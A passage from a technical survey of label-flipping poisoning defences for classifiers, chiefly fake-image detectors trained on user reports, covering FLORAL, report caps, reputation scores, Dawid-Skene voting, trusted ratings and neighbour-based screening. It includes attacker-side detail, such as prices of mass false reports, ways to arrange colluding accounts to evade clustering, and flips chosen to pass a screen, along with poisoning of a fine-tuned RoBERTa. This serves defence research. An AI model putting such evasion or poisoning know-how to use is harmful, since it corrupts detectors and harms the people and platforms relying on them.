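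A method that relabels each point to match its nearest neighbours beat FLORAL under the alfa attack on the Moon dataset, finishing at 0.954 against FLORAL's 0.902 with 10% of labels flipped. But the relabelling method lost nearly nine points on clean data.

The comparison is biased both for and against FLORAL. Bal and colleagues tried several values of $k$ on Moon and reported the best, whereas an operator would have to choose one without knowing the flip rate. But they also set the rival defences using the true flip rate, which an operator wouldn't know either. On the digits, the attacker chose its flips by the same rule that FLORAL uses in training, so that result is weak evidence about other attacks.

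The largest test used IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Each training set held 20,000 reviews, some of them falsely labelled. Bal and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify these reviews. They also trained support vector machines, with and without FLORAL, on the 768 numbers that a fine-tuned RoBERTa uses to represent each review.

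| Labels flipped | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Ordinary support vector machine | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| 25% | 0.861 | 0.889 | 0.890 |
| 35% | 0.805 | 0.866 | 0.871 |
| 40% | 0.772 | 0.858 | 0.864 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, FLORAL scored 0.8636, 8.4 points above fine-tuned RoBERTa's best score at any stage of training, 0.7792. The ordinary support vector machine also beat RoBERTa, by 7.9 points. So only about half a point of FLORAL's lead came from flipping labels during training, and the rest came from putting a simple classifier on fixed features.

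This makes sense because fine-tuning lets false labels change the features, whereas with fixed features they can only move the classifier's boundary. An operator could get most of the benefit without FLORAL by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the classifier.

Even that conclusion is tentative, because Bal and colleagues do not make clear whether the features came from a RoBERTa they had fine-tuned on correct labels. If so, the support vector machines had an advantage over the poisoned RoBERTa, and an operator could reproduce it only by training the encoder on trusted labels. Fixed features also do not stop attacks on a single group, which still worked when Jagielski and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a face classifier.

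FLORAL would be hard to run at a detector's scale because this type of support vector machine compares every training point with every other. Going from 20,000 reviews to the 1,020,000 images in the running example would multiply the number of comparisons by about 2,600. An operator could train on a sample, but a small sample might contain very few images from a new generator.

All of these tests measured overall accuracy, which can stay high even when a detector misses every image from one generator. None used fake images, and no later study appears to have tried FLORAL on them. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) considers a much stronger attacker than FLORAL's, one who knows everything about the training process and chooses which labels to flip to cause the kind of damage that researchers had associated with tampering directly with model updates.

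Newer methods have moved away from training on particular label flips. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) borrows from adversarial training but relaxes the loss over datasets close to the one supplied, so training can give suspicious examples less weight. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the correct labels are the only solution to the relaxed problem. *rSDNet* (2026) aims to handle false labels and adversarial examples with a single training method.

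## Limiting what false reporters can change

An operator that trains a classifier on user reports can limit how much each reporter influences it. Most such limits work against an attacker with a few accounts but fail against one with hundreds. Mail providers have faced attackers with far more than that since at least 2010.

### Recorded abuse

In June 2010 Microsoft sued alleged spammer Boris Mizhen and several other defendants. Scarrow (2010), writing for Microsoft in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, said the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* puts the alleged volume at up to 200,000 messages a day moved from junk folders to inboxes. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) reports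 that an associate of Mizhen also cited the false marks as proof that users wanted the mail.

Other spammers vote from stolen accounts. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where bots used compromised accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. Their detection method flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised.

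Bursztein (2018), then working at Google, described false reporting at Gmail in *Attacks against machine learning*. Spammers reported masses of spam as "not spam", and made at least four large attempts to skew the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein also described people reporting good content as bad to hurt a competitor, take revenge or cover their tracks.

These cases show that attackers cast false votes and why, but not how those votes changed the trained filter. Ramachandran and colleagues say the mislabelling lets a spammer's addresses keep sending for longer, but the attempts on Gmail might have achieved a lot or nothing.

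Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes a test in which Kaspersky, a security company, poisoned the training data of its own model, which quarantines suspicious mail. To simulate an attacker who wanted one company's mail quarantined, Kaspersky added spam with headers that imitated that company's. Once these messages exceeded 5% of the training data, the model leaned strongly towards quarantining the company's genuine mail, while its overall scores barely moved on test data with the same share of poison. With 100 million training messages, an attacker would have to send more than 5 million, which Kaspersky thinks its monitoring would probably catch. Strictly, this was not label flipping, because the planted messages really were spam.

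The cases from 2026 show what false reports cost, though they concern complaints that get content taken down, and nothing connects them to training a detector. *短视频平台恶意投诉成黑产* (Qi Shaoqian, 2026), a Beijing News investigation, covers the sale of malicious reports on Chinese short-video platforms. One seller offered 500 scripted reports for 25 yuan. Another claimed to have about a thousand accounts and charged 0.8 yuan per report. At 0.8 yuan each, the 501 false labels that would outnumber the honest ones in the running example would cost about 400 yuan, or roughly $60.

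Some of the people behind these complaints want money. PetaPixel's *Scammers Are Extorting Instagram Users With Bogus Copyright Strikes* (2026) describes how the owner of a historical photography page paid $50 to have false claims withdrawn, then immediately received more. If a detector has learned to label a photographer's genuine pictures as fake, that photographer could be blackmailed in the same way.

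### Caps and decaying weights

Bursztein advises operators not to let a small group of users or network addresses supply much of the training data. To prevent this, operators can cap the number of reports that count from each account or give each additional report from the same account less weight.

In the running example, 400 accounts each send five false reports about a new generator, against 500 honest reports. Suppose the honest reports come from 500 different people and are all correct. The table compares a cap of one report per account with a rule that gives each report from an account half the weight of that account's previous one.

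| Rule | Weight of false reports | Flip rate for the generator | Accounts needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report counts fully | 2,000 | 80% | 101 |
| Each further report counts half as much | 775 | 61% | 259 |
| Only one report per account counts | 400 | 44% | 501 |

The cap brings the flip rate below one half and forces the attacker to find another 101 accounts. Under the halving rule, no account can count for more than two reports, however many it sends.

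The cap helps only if honest users send fewer reports per account than the attacker does. If 100 people had sent the 500 honest reports, five each, the cap would cut those reports to 100 and the flip rate would stay at 80%. Even with 500 honest reporters, if they mislabel 15% of these fakes, 475 of the 900 capped reports are false (53%), and the attacker's 400 accounts are enough to succeed.

Attackers can also gain an advantage early on, when few honest reports have arrived. In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain that Gmail's training relied heavily on users' reports, and that their scarcity at the start of a new campaign was a severe problem. If an operator retrains after only 100 honest reports about a generator, 101 capped accounts are enough to outnumber them. Taylor and colleagues add that treating unreported mail as legitimate could put most of a new kind of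 spam into training with the wrong label. An operator that treats every undisputed "real" answer as correct makes the same mistake, even when there is no attacker.

The main weakness of a cap per account is that an attacker can easily get more accounts. Caps per network address have the same problem, since an attacker can report through a botnet, a group of hijacked computers with their own addresses. Caps can also exclude legitimate users. A business customer that forwards its users' clicks looks like a single account, so a cap of one would discard nearly everything those users send.

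### Reputation from past accuracy

Operators can instead give more weight to reports from people who have been right before. Facebook did something like this in 2018 with users who flagged news as false. *Facebook flags users who try to 'game' fact-checking effort* (2018) describes a score from zero to one for how reliable a person's flags are. The score fell if the person kept flagging accurate stories. Facebook denied having an overall trust score for its users. Tessa Lyons, the product manager, said in South China Morning Post's *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news* that people often flag a story because they disagree with it or want to hurt the publisher.

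An attacker can easily build a good reputation and then use it to send false reports. Suppose the operator weights each report by $(c+1)/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of the account's earlier reports that staff have checked and $c$ is the number that were correct. A newcomer's report counts for 0.5, while a report from an attacker's account that has sent three correct reports about obvious images, all checked by staff, counts for 0.8. With one report per account, the attacker's 400 accounts have a total weight of 320 and 500 honest newcomers have 250. The flip rate is then 56%, compared with 44% under the cap alone.

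Stolen accounts keep the reputation their owners built, and an account's age doesn't prove much either. Aaj Tak's *इंस्टाग्राम, फेसुबक और यूट्यूब* reports that India Today found five websites selling mass reports, one of which advertises reports from old accounts that look active. Nobody has confirmed that these services work.

Scoring reporters on their past accuracy also requires a way to judge which reports were correct without relying on the detector. A user who correctly reports a fake that the detector missed is disagreeing with the detector, so scoring users by their agreement with it would lower the scores of the reporters an operator most needs. Scoring them by their agreement with other users fails once enough of those users are dishonest.

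Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested such a system by running X's published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. Community Notes lets users of X write and rate corrections to posts. Its algorithm publishes a note only if people with differing views find it helpful, and it discards raters who match the final decisions less than two thirds of the time.

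The filter removed most bad raters while they made up less than about 10% of all raters. At about 12%, if they voted against every helpful note they saw, the filter stopped working and all the helpful notes went unpublished. The bad raters had shifted the consensus, so the filter was judging them by decisions they had helped to make.

On Community Notes, attackers who voted down only notes with a chosen political slant needed to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of those notes, and other notes were unaffected. When the honest raters were biased or polarised, as few as 5% could suppress most of the targeted notes. People who send false reports about one generator resemble these attackers, because they can report truthfully on everything else. But Community Notes handles opinions about political posts, so these percentages may not apply to labels of "real" or "fake".

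Facebook used its reputation score as one of many signals for deciding which flagged posts fact-checkers should see first. This is safer than using the score to weight labels, because an attacker with a false reputation can get a post reviewed sooner but still has to fool the reviewer.

### Finding accounts that act together

Ramachandran and colleagues caught the webmail voters by clustering accounts with similar behaviour instead of judging each one alone. They report a false positive rate of 0.17% and say the method was nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods at finding bots that send spam from stolen accounts.

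Reports from careless attackers are easy to group. The Instagram page owner received several claims at once from the same email address, and said that Meta's system did not appear to detect this. A detector's operator could look for reports that come from the same network address or device, arrive in a burst, or focus suspiciously on the same uploaders.

Comparing the images that accounts report may not reveal the false reporters. In the running example, 400 accounts can report 2,000 different images without any two reporting the same one, so an operator who looked only for overlapping reports would find none. The images all come from the same generator, however, and if the operator can recognise them, 400 accounts that all label them "real" stand out. Honest users who mistake the same fakes for photographs would stand out too, and excluding them could deprive the operator of their honest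 reports on other subjects.

### Requiring independent agreement

An operator could require, say, three accounts to agree about an image before training on it. If reporters choose their own images, this can help the attacker, who can arrange the 2,000 false reports in groups of three to produce 666 labels. The 500 honest reports may each concern a different image, in which case none qualifies and the flip rate for the generator rises from 80% to 100%.

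The attacker's accounts now have to report the same images, which gives a clustering method more evidence. A careful attacker can still vary which accounts are grouped together. Each account would join five groups and share them with ten different accounts, so no two accounts would need to share a group more than once. The pattern appears only in the whole network, where the 400 accounts often agree with each other and rarely with anyone else.

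Requiring agreement works far better if the operator chooses who judges each image. Suppose the round's 20,000 reports come from 4,000 accounts, 400 of which belong to the attacker. If the operator shows each image to three accounts picked at random and the honest ones are always right, the attacker gets a majority on 2.8% of images. With five accounts per image, the share falls to 0.9%.

Honest mistakes remove much of this benefit. If honest users mistake 30% of the new generator's fakes for photographs, a random vote on one of its fakes is wrong 37% of the time, and a majority of three is wrong on 31% of them. Most of the remaining error comes from honest users, so adding voters reduces it slowly, and a majority of five would still be wrong on 27%.

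Random assignment also throws away the best evidence some reporters have, such as a photographer's knowledge of her own picture.

The attacker needs a majority only on the images they want mislabeled. *RDPP-TD* (2025), a paper on data collected by people's phones, makes this point about collusion in general, noting that colluders can succeed with just over half the workers on one task, whatever their share of the whole workforce. This is another reason for the operator to keep assignments random and hidden until the moment of voting.

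A stricter rule can protect one label but make the other easier to falsify. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), a study of poisoned malware detectors, labelled a program harmless only if all 13 antivirus engines agreed. An attacker who wants malware labelled harmless must fool every engine, but one who wants a harmless program labelled malicious needs to fool only one. Similarly, if an image counted as real only when every voter said so, a single false reporter could turn a genuine photograph into a "fake" training image. Requiring unanimity for both labels prevents this, but it means discarding every image on which anyone disagrees.

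### Combining votes from unequal reporters

Majority voting gives careful and careless reporters equal weight. In the late 1970s, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each person's error rates from the votes themselves. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls the move from majority voting to such models a milestone.

Suppose that reporter $m$ mislabels a share $a_m$ of fakes and a share $b_m$ of real images, and that a share $p$ of all images are fake. The model adds up the evidence for "fake" as

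$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \sum_{m \text{ said fake}} \ln\frac{1-a_m}{b_m} + \sum_{m \text{ said real}} \ln\frac{a_m}{1-b_m}$$

and chooses "fake" if the total is positive. Take a careful reporter who is wrong 5% of the time and three hasty ones who are each wrong 35% of the time, with real and fake images equally common. The careful one says "fake", which adds 2.94. The others say "real", and each subtracts 0.62. The total is 1.09, or a 75% chance that the image is fake, although the majority said otherwise.

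The operator doesn't know the error rates in advance, so it estimates them in a loop:

1. Take the majority answer for each image as a first guess.
2. Compare each reporter's votes with the current answers to estimate $a_m$ and $b_m$.
3. Use the formula to calculate a new probability for each image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

A reporter who lies about everything does little harm here, because once the loop estimates that someone is wrong 90% of the time, it treats that person's vote of "real" as evidence for "fake".

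In simulations, Dawid and Skene's method copes well with a few adversarial reporters. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversarial. With five votes per item, the method recovered 94.4% of the labels, compared with 88.1% for votes weighted by reliability and 87.3% for a plain majority. Its lead grew when annotators' error rates differed between the two classes, because it estimates a separate rate for each class.

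Simple weighting can be worse than no weighting. In another simulation, *Confident in the Crowd* (2021), a weighted majority vote was less accurate than a plain one when adversaries made up about 30% of the workers. The better probabilistic methods stayed accurate with up to about 35% adversaries, but their results became much more erratic from run to run. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) found that Dawid and Skene's method did better than the paper's own models when few annotators were adversarial and worse when many were. Its adversaries gave random answers to questions with several possible labels, which is a much milder attack than agreeing on one false answer.

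Collusion breaks the method because the formula combines the votes as though each account made mistakes independently. Suppose one attacker controls five accounts, and each has an estimated error rate of 10% because it reported truthfully on other images. All five call a new fake "real". The model multiplies the five odds of 9 to 1 together and gets 59,049 to 1 that the image is real. Three honest reporters of the same quality who say "fake" reduce this only to 81 to 1. Because the five votes came from one person, they should have counted for 9 to 1 at most on the model's own estimates, and the three honest reports would have outweighed them.

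The loop can make matters worse if colluders hold the majority on enough images. Step 1 then treats their answers as the truth, and step 2 rates the honest reporters as less reliable because they disagree. The model cannot distinguish the honest group from the colluders unless it is given some of the correct answers.

### How a few trusted ratings help

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proved that an operator can overcome even a dishonest majority by rating a small number of items itself. Reliable raters roughly agree with each other, so if they make up a share $\alpha$ of all raters, they form one group of at least that size. There can be at most $1/\alpha$ separate groups that large. If one rater in five is reliable, there are at most five such groups, and the operator can compare each group's ratings with its own and keep the group that matches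 best.

The operator needs its own ratings when honest raters are in the minority. Without them, a dishonest group could copy the honest group's pattern of votes but apply it to different items, and the operator could not tell which group was honest.

Most pairs of raters have no items in common, so the method cannot rely on comparing raters in pairs. Instead, it fills in the missing ratings by searching for a table with as few distinct patterns as possible. The operator assigns items to raters at random and rates its own items after everyone else has voted, so that nobody can adjust their votes to match the operator's ratings.

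To find the best share $\beta$ of the items with an average loss in quality of at most $\varepsilon$, each rater must judge about $1/(\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4)$ items and the operator about $1/(\beta\varepsilon^2)$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Neither number grows with the size of the dataset. For $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the operator must judge about 200 items, but each rater must judge about 2.5 million. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary. The result proves that trusted ratings can work, but it can't be used to estimate how many reports a detector needs.

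*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) studies raters who judge only a few items each. Suppose good raters judge $r$ random true-or-false items and get each one wrong with probability $p$. If the share of good raters exceeds $1/(2-2p)^r$, a constant number of verified answers is enough to recover almost all the others. For five items and 15% error, the threshold is 7%. However, the proof requires on the order of $n^r$ raters for $n$ items, or about $10^{17}$ people for the 2,500 images from the new generator.

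Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, need only one trusted annotator instead of a set of verified answers. They split the annotators into two groups based on how often each pair agrees, and use the trusted annotator to identify the honest group. They then merge the suspected adversaries' answers into a single vote and count it alongside the honest ones. If all five accounts are suspected, they share one vote, and an honest person placed in the wrong group still has some say. The method requires more than four honest annotators when there are two possible answers, and assumes that the adversaries can't see how honest people voted.

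Trusted ratings can mislead if the operator draws them at random from the whole round. In the running example, one report in eight concerns the new generator. Suppose the attacker's accounts also judged random images from the round, lying about those from the new generator and telling the truth about the rest. They would match the operator's ratings 87.5% of the time. Honest users who are wrong about 15% of images would match only 85% of the time, so a ranking by overall agreement would put the attackers first. If the operator instead rated ten images from the new generator, the attackers would match none of those ratings and honest users would match eight or nine.

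### Human review of disputed images

Trusted ratings of disputed images usually have to come from a person. At a minute each, reviewing all 20,000 reports in the round would take 333 hours, while reviewing only the 2,500 about the new generator would take 42 hours.

Large platforms find it impractical to check every report by hand. Mediafax's *O nouă escrocherie pe Instagram. Utilizatorii sunt șantajați cu închiderea conturilor* reports that Meta told an Indian court it received too many copyright complaints to do so. Attackers can also add to the queue cheaply. One seller that Qi found offered 5,000 scripted reports for 60 yuan, which would take a reviewer 83 hours to check at a minute each. Grouping the reports and checking a sample from each group takes less time, whereas reviewing them strictly in order of arrival lets the attacker decide what the reviewer sees.

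Qi also tested how a platform handles a false complaint by reporting a colleague's video, with the colleague's permission, for a breach of privacy. Qi cited a blurred figure in the background and claimed to have filed a police report. The platform removed the video two hours later, and the colleague's appeal failed. A security specialist told Qi that automated checks on such platforms tend to take content down first and review it afterwards, and can't judge whether the evidence is genuine. For a detector, the equivalent safeguard is to keep a disputed image out of training until someone has checked it. The operator loses one training image this way, but accepting the report unchecked would let an attacker choose the image's label.

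Reporters can forge the evidence they supply. The Indian Express' *How cybercriminals are exploiting a Meta copyright loophole* describes court filings in which video creators allege that scammers replaced the contents of an old Facebook post with a creator's new video and kept the original date, so Meta's system treated the copy as the earlier work. A reviewer who uses dates to judge whether a photograph is genuine should check when a server first received that exact file, because the date on a post may belong to earlier content.

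The review sample also has to include confirmed answers, because an attacker can confirm the detector's mistakes.

How much review helps depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If they check every label for the new generator and mistake 15% of its fakes for photographs, the flip rate falls from 80% to 15%. If they do only as well as the people in the OpenFake survey did on Imagen 3, they will label 51% of the fakes "real", and the detector will still learn the wrong answer from the reviewers' mistakes alone.

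## Screening reported labels before training

An operator can use software to check reported labels before training and delete, correct or hold back those that look wrong. Most checks compare a label with the labels on similar images, or with a model's prediction. They work well when most of the labels on similar images are correct. But when an attacker has supplied most of the labels for a new generator, as in the running example, they can remove the correct labels and keep the false ones.

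### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes a rule that checks each training example in turn and changes its label if the most similar examples have a different label.

1. Find the $k$ other training examples closest to it.
2. Find the most common label among them, and the share of them that have it.
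3. If that share is at least a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the example that label. Otherwise leave it alone.

If a user reports a fake portrait as real, but nine of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled "fake", then with a threshold of 0.8 the rule changes the reported label to "fake".

Paudice and colleagues tested the relabelling rule on simple linear classifiers for breast-cancer records, handwritten 1s and 7s, and spam, each trained on only 100 examples. Flipping the most damaging 20% of labels multiplied the error rate by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5, respectively. Relabelling brought the error close to its original level on the cancer records and spam, and slightly above it on the digits. When there was no attack, the rule made the classifiers slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels where the classes overlap. The rule also needs some trusted data, since Paudice and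 colleagues chose $k$ using 100 correctly labelled examples.

They expected an aggressive attacker to flip examples far from the boundary between classes, where a false label stands out among correct ones. They left for future work attacks in which the flipped examples make each other's false labels look correct. False reports about one generator are such an attack.

The table shows how relabelling affects such a group, assuming that an image's neighbours are a random selection of other images from the same generator and that a simple majority of them decides its label.

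| Flip rate before relabelling | After, with 9 neighbours | After, with 99 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | under 1% |
| 44% | 37% | 13% |
| 80% | 98% | over 99% |

The neighbour vote strengthens whichever label is already in the majority. In the running example, the attacker's 2,000 false labels outnumber the 500 honest ones, so the vote changes nearly all of the honest labels to "real". A cap of one report per account lowers the flip rate to 44%, which is low enough for relabelling to help. An operator should therefore apply limits on reporters before any neighbour vote.

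### Rejecting data that lowers accuracy

Another way to judge a training example is to train with and without it and compare the results. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, call this Reject On Negative Impact. For each new message, they drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random, trained the filter with and without the new message, and counted how many validation messages the filter classified correctly each time. They did this five times and rejected the message if adding it greatly reduced the average number of correct classifications.

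They tested it on spam stuffed with dictionary words, which teaches a filter that ordinary words are signs of spam. Each such message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, whereas ordinary spam cost it at most 4.4. A threshold between those figures caught every attack message and no others. (The labels here were correct, because the attack messages really were spam.)

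The method failed against messages designed to block one particular future email. That email was not in the validation sample, so the method did not detect the damage.

A detector's operator would have the same problem. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 verified images right when trained without a batch of reports, and 82 when trained with it. The operator rejects the batch. But if none of those 100 images comes from the new generator, 2,000 false labels on that generator's images might not change the count.

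Adding verified images from the generator helps less than one might expect. If the current detector catches only 5% of that generator's fakes, false labels can lower that rate by at most five points. The attack does its damage by keeping the rate from rising, so an operator should also be suspicious when 2,500 reports about a generator don't improve detection of its images.

Testing reports one at a time also takes a lot of compute. Running five trials for each of 20,000 reports means training 100,000 small models, plus the models used for comparison. Testing batches takes less compute, but when a batch mixes honest and false reports, their effects are hard to separate.

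### Flagging labels that a model finds improbable

In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) look for labels that contradict a model's predictions. A model might have memorised a label it trained on, so they use cross-validation to check each label with a model that did not train on it.

1. Split the data into five parts. Train on four and predict the fifth, and repeat until every image has a prediction.
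2. For each label, average the probability that the models gave it on the images that have it. These averages are the thresholds.
3. Flag an image if the probability of the other label reaches that label's threshold.

Suppose images labelled "fake" have an average score of 0.85. A picture reported as real is flagged if it scores 0.93 but not if it scores 0.70, even though a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would call a picture scoring 0.70 fake. Using averages as thresholds corrects for a model that is generally overconfident or underconfident about one of the labels.

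The method is good at finding ordinary mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had the broader label "projectile". They also found errors in MNIST, which people had presumed to be error-free. Their software, cleanlab, is open source.

These screening methods assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an image's true class. Flips chosen by an attacker break that assumption, because 80% of the new generator's fakes have false labels while almost no other fakes do. Cross-validation doesn't help, because each model still trains on about 1,600 false labels and 400 correct ones for the new generator's images. It therefore gives those images a score of about 0.2, which agrees with the false labels.

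If images labelled "real" have an average probability of 0.95 of being real, the new generator's images, at 0.8, fall below that threshold and the method flags none of them. If the average is 0.75, the method flags all 500 honest labels. The 2,000 false labels stay in the data in both cases.

### Defences built for fake-image detectors

*Defending deepfake detector against data poisoning attacks*, a University of Missouri master's thesis, addresses almost exactly this problem. It considers attackers who mislabel fake images used to train a detector, and proposes a separate "protector" model to distinguish those images from correctly labelled ones. The protector reportedly also recognises types of mislabelled fakes it has not seen before, which would make it suitable for an operator facing a new generator. The approach is worth trying, but the abstract is not enough to justify relying on it,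 because it gives no figures for the high accuracy and recall reported and does not name the protector's architecture or test data.

*Deepfake Detection Fighting against Noisy Label Attack* (2024) first simulates the blending marks of face-swapping on training faces, whose labels may be false. The resulting images are fake whether the originals were real or fake, so they can be reliably labeled as fake. A second component is trained on these images to recognize fakes. It filters out training images with suspicious labels and corrects those labels before returning the images to training. The paper reports that its detector does much better than competitors under a label attack.

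The method depends on a mark that the operator knows how to imitate. A fully generated picture has no seam where one face was pasted over another, so simulated blending might not help to identify it.

### Features that false labels cannot change

Software needs feature vectors to find an image's neighbours, and Dey and Islam show why taking them from the detector itself, the obvious source, can fail. They used FLIP, the attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels, to flip 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels. They then scored each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that had a different label, using features from different networks in turn. The table gives the results for an attack meant to get dogs with the trigger classified as cats.

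| Source of the features | AUROC for finding flipped labels |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a frozen encoder | 0.967 |
| Same network trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

AUROC is the chance that a random flipped label gets a more suspicious score than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. As the poisoned network learned the false labels, it moved the mislabelled dogs in among the cats in its feature space, where their labels matched their neighbours' labels. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, so the flips couldn't change its features. The last row is only a control, since an operator with correct labels would have nothing to check, but it shows that the trained network's features were not poor in themselves.

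Checking the poisoned network's loss on each image also worked badly, though it takes almost no effort. To catch 90% of the flipped labels on the dog images, an operator would have had to delete 29,393 correctly labelled images.

Dey and Islam got their best results from a check based on class averages. For each label, they averaged the frozen feature vectors of all images with that label, dropped the fifth furthest from the average, and averaged the rest. They considered an image suspicious if it matched another class's average better than the average for its own label. They deleted the most suspicious images, retrained the network, and measured attack success. This is the share of images with the trigger that the network put in the attacker's chosen class.

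They compared this with SPECTRE, an established defence that searches each class for unusual images using the poisoned network's own features.

| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, no defence | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
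| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class, while screening with class averages required deleting only about 6% of the data and gave better results. SPECTRE is much more efficient when given the class the attacker chose, but an operator wouldn't know which class that is.

Screening with the frozen encoder also takes less time. Computing the features and checking the labels added about 8% to the time needed to train the network once. SPECTRE doubled the training time, because the operator has to train a poisoned network before examining its internal representations. The frozen encoder's features for an image don't change between rounds, so an operator who stores them needs to process only the new images in each round.

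Deleting suspicious images did not always remove the backdoor. Attack success stayed at 24% to 25% on three of the four class pairs (dog to cat, cat to dog and car to truck), though ordinary confusion between similar animals accounts for a few of those percentage points. Dey and Islam had counted beforehand how many images in each pair could be given the other class's label before the neighbour check would reject them, which happens when more than half of an image's neighbours have a different label. The count was zero for trucks labelled "deer" and 72, 82 and 265 for the other pairs, so the attacker had some flips on those pairs that the check would accept.

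### Better detection can leave a worse model

An operator who chooses a screen by AUROC may not get the one that best reduces attack success. On the dog images, with the frozen features, the neighbour check had an AUROC of 0.967, confident learning 0.959 and class averages 0.951. But when Dey and Islam deleted the same number of images with each screen and retrained, attack success was 53.6% after the neighbour check, 67.3% after confident learning and 25.7% after class averages. AUROC measures the whole ranking, but a screen deletes only the top-ranked images, and class averages were much more precise among those.

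Dey and Islam then gave the attacker the screen's encoder and code, so it could choose flips that would look normal. The class-average check, the best until then, caught only 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it. The simpler neighbour check caught 58.5% of the same flips. It was also harder to evade. At the same level of stealth, the attacker could find 579 flips that would pass the class-average check but only five that would pass the neighbour check.

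However, switching checks did not protect the retrained model. With 5% of the data deleted, attack success was about 24% with the class-average check, which the attacker had prepared for, and 22% with the neighbour check, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This was despite the neighbour check catching 45% of those flips, compared with 28% for the class-average check.

Screening still made the attacker's job harder. Flips that looked normal planted a weaker backdoor, so even though the screen deleted few of them, the attack's success rate was far below the 95% that the unrestricted attack achieved. This attacker only chose which labels to flip, though, and a more capable one that redesigned the whole attack around the screen might do better.

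All of these tests used CIFAR-10, which is easier to screen than reports about a new generator for two reasons. First, about 1,400 of the 5,000 dogs in the training set had flipped labels, so most dogs were still labelled correctly, whereas most of the generator's images in the running example are mislabelled. Second, CIFAR-10's labels describe what is in the picture, which is how general encoders tend to group images. DINOv2's nearest neighbours identify the correct CIFAR-10 class 96.3% of the time.

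### Whether fakes have fake neighbours

A neighbour vote may compare an image with the wrong images when the labels are "real" and "fake", because these labels do not describe what is in a picture. For example, a fake portrait may be closer to a real portrait than to a fake landscape.

*NS-Net* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined this with CLIP, the encoder behind many recent detectors, using 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 images from the generator SDXL. When the generated images showed unrelated subjects, CLIP's features formed separate real and fake clusters. When Yan and colleagues generated the images from captions of the real photographs, so that the subjects matched, the real and fake features were mixed together. The separation in the first test was therefore partly due to subject matter.

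An image's nearest neighbours in CLIP's feature space can still indicate whether it is real or fake. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) classified images by whether their closest examples in that space were real or fake. The fake examples all came from ProGAN, an early generator. On newer kinds of generator, this method was 82% to 84% accurate on average, compared with 53% to 58% for networks trained on the same images. Its accuracy ranged from about 70% to 90% depending on the generator.

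In the running example's round of 20,000 reports, a screen that was 83% accurate on every kind of image would contradict 1,660 of the 2,000 false reports, but also 3,060 of the 18,000 honest ones. Deleting all of them would lower the round's flip rate from 10% to about 2%, but nearly two thirds of the deleted labels would have been correct. That could be worthwhile if the screen's errors were spread evenly, but they tend to be concentrated in images from particular generators.

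DINOv2, the encoder that made dogs with flipped labels easy to find in Dey and Islam's study, did little to separate fake images from real photographs in another test. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) measured how far each image was from its five nearest neighbours among 1,000 real photographs, expecting fakes to be further away. The AUROC was 0.57 overall and ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 across seven generators. Their reference set contained no fakes, and they tried only one version of the method, so a screen that also compared images with known fakes might do better.

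By contrast, *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) found that CLIP places real images in a cluster and most generated ones outside it. The choice of encoder probably explains some of the disagreement. Ojha and colleagues also found that encoders trained only on ImageNet were much worse than CLIP at separating real images from fake ones.

Distance may be the wrong measure for another reason. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) found that human and AI-generated paintings are close together in the full space but separate along the few directions in which CLIP's features vary most. An ordinary neighbour search uses all the directions at once, so differences in what the paintings depict could hide this separation.

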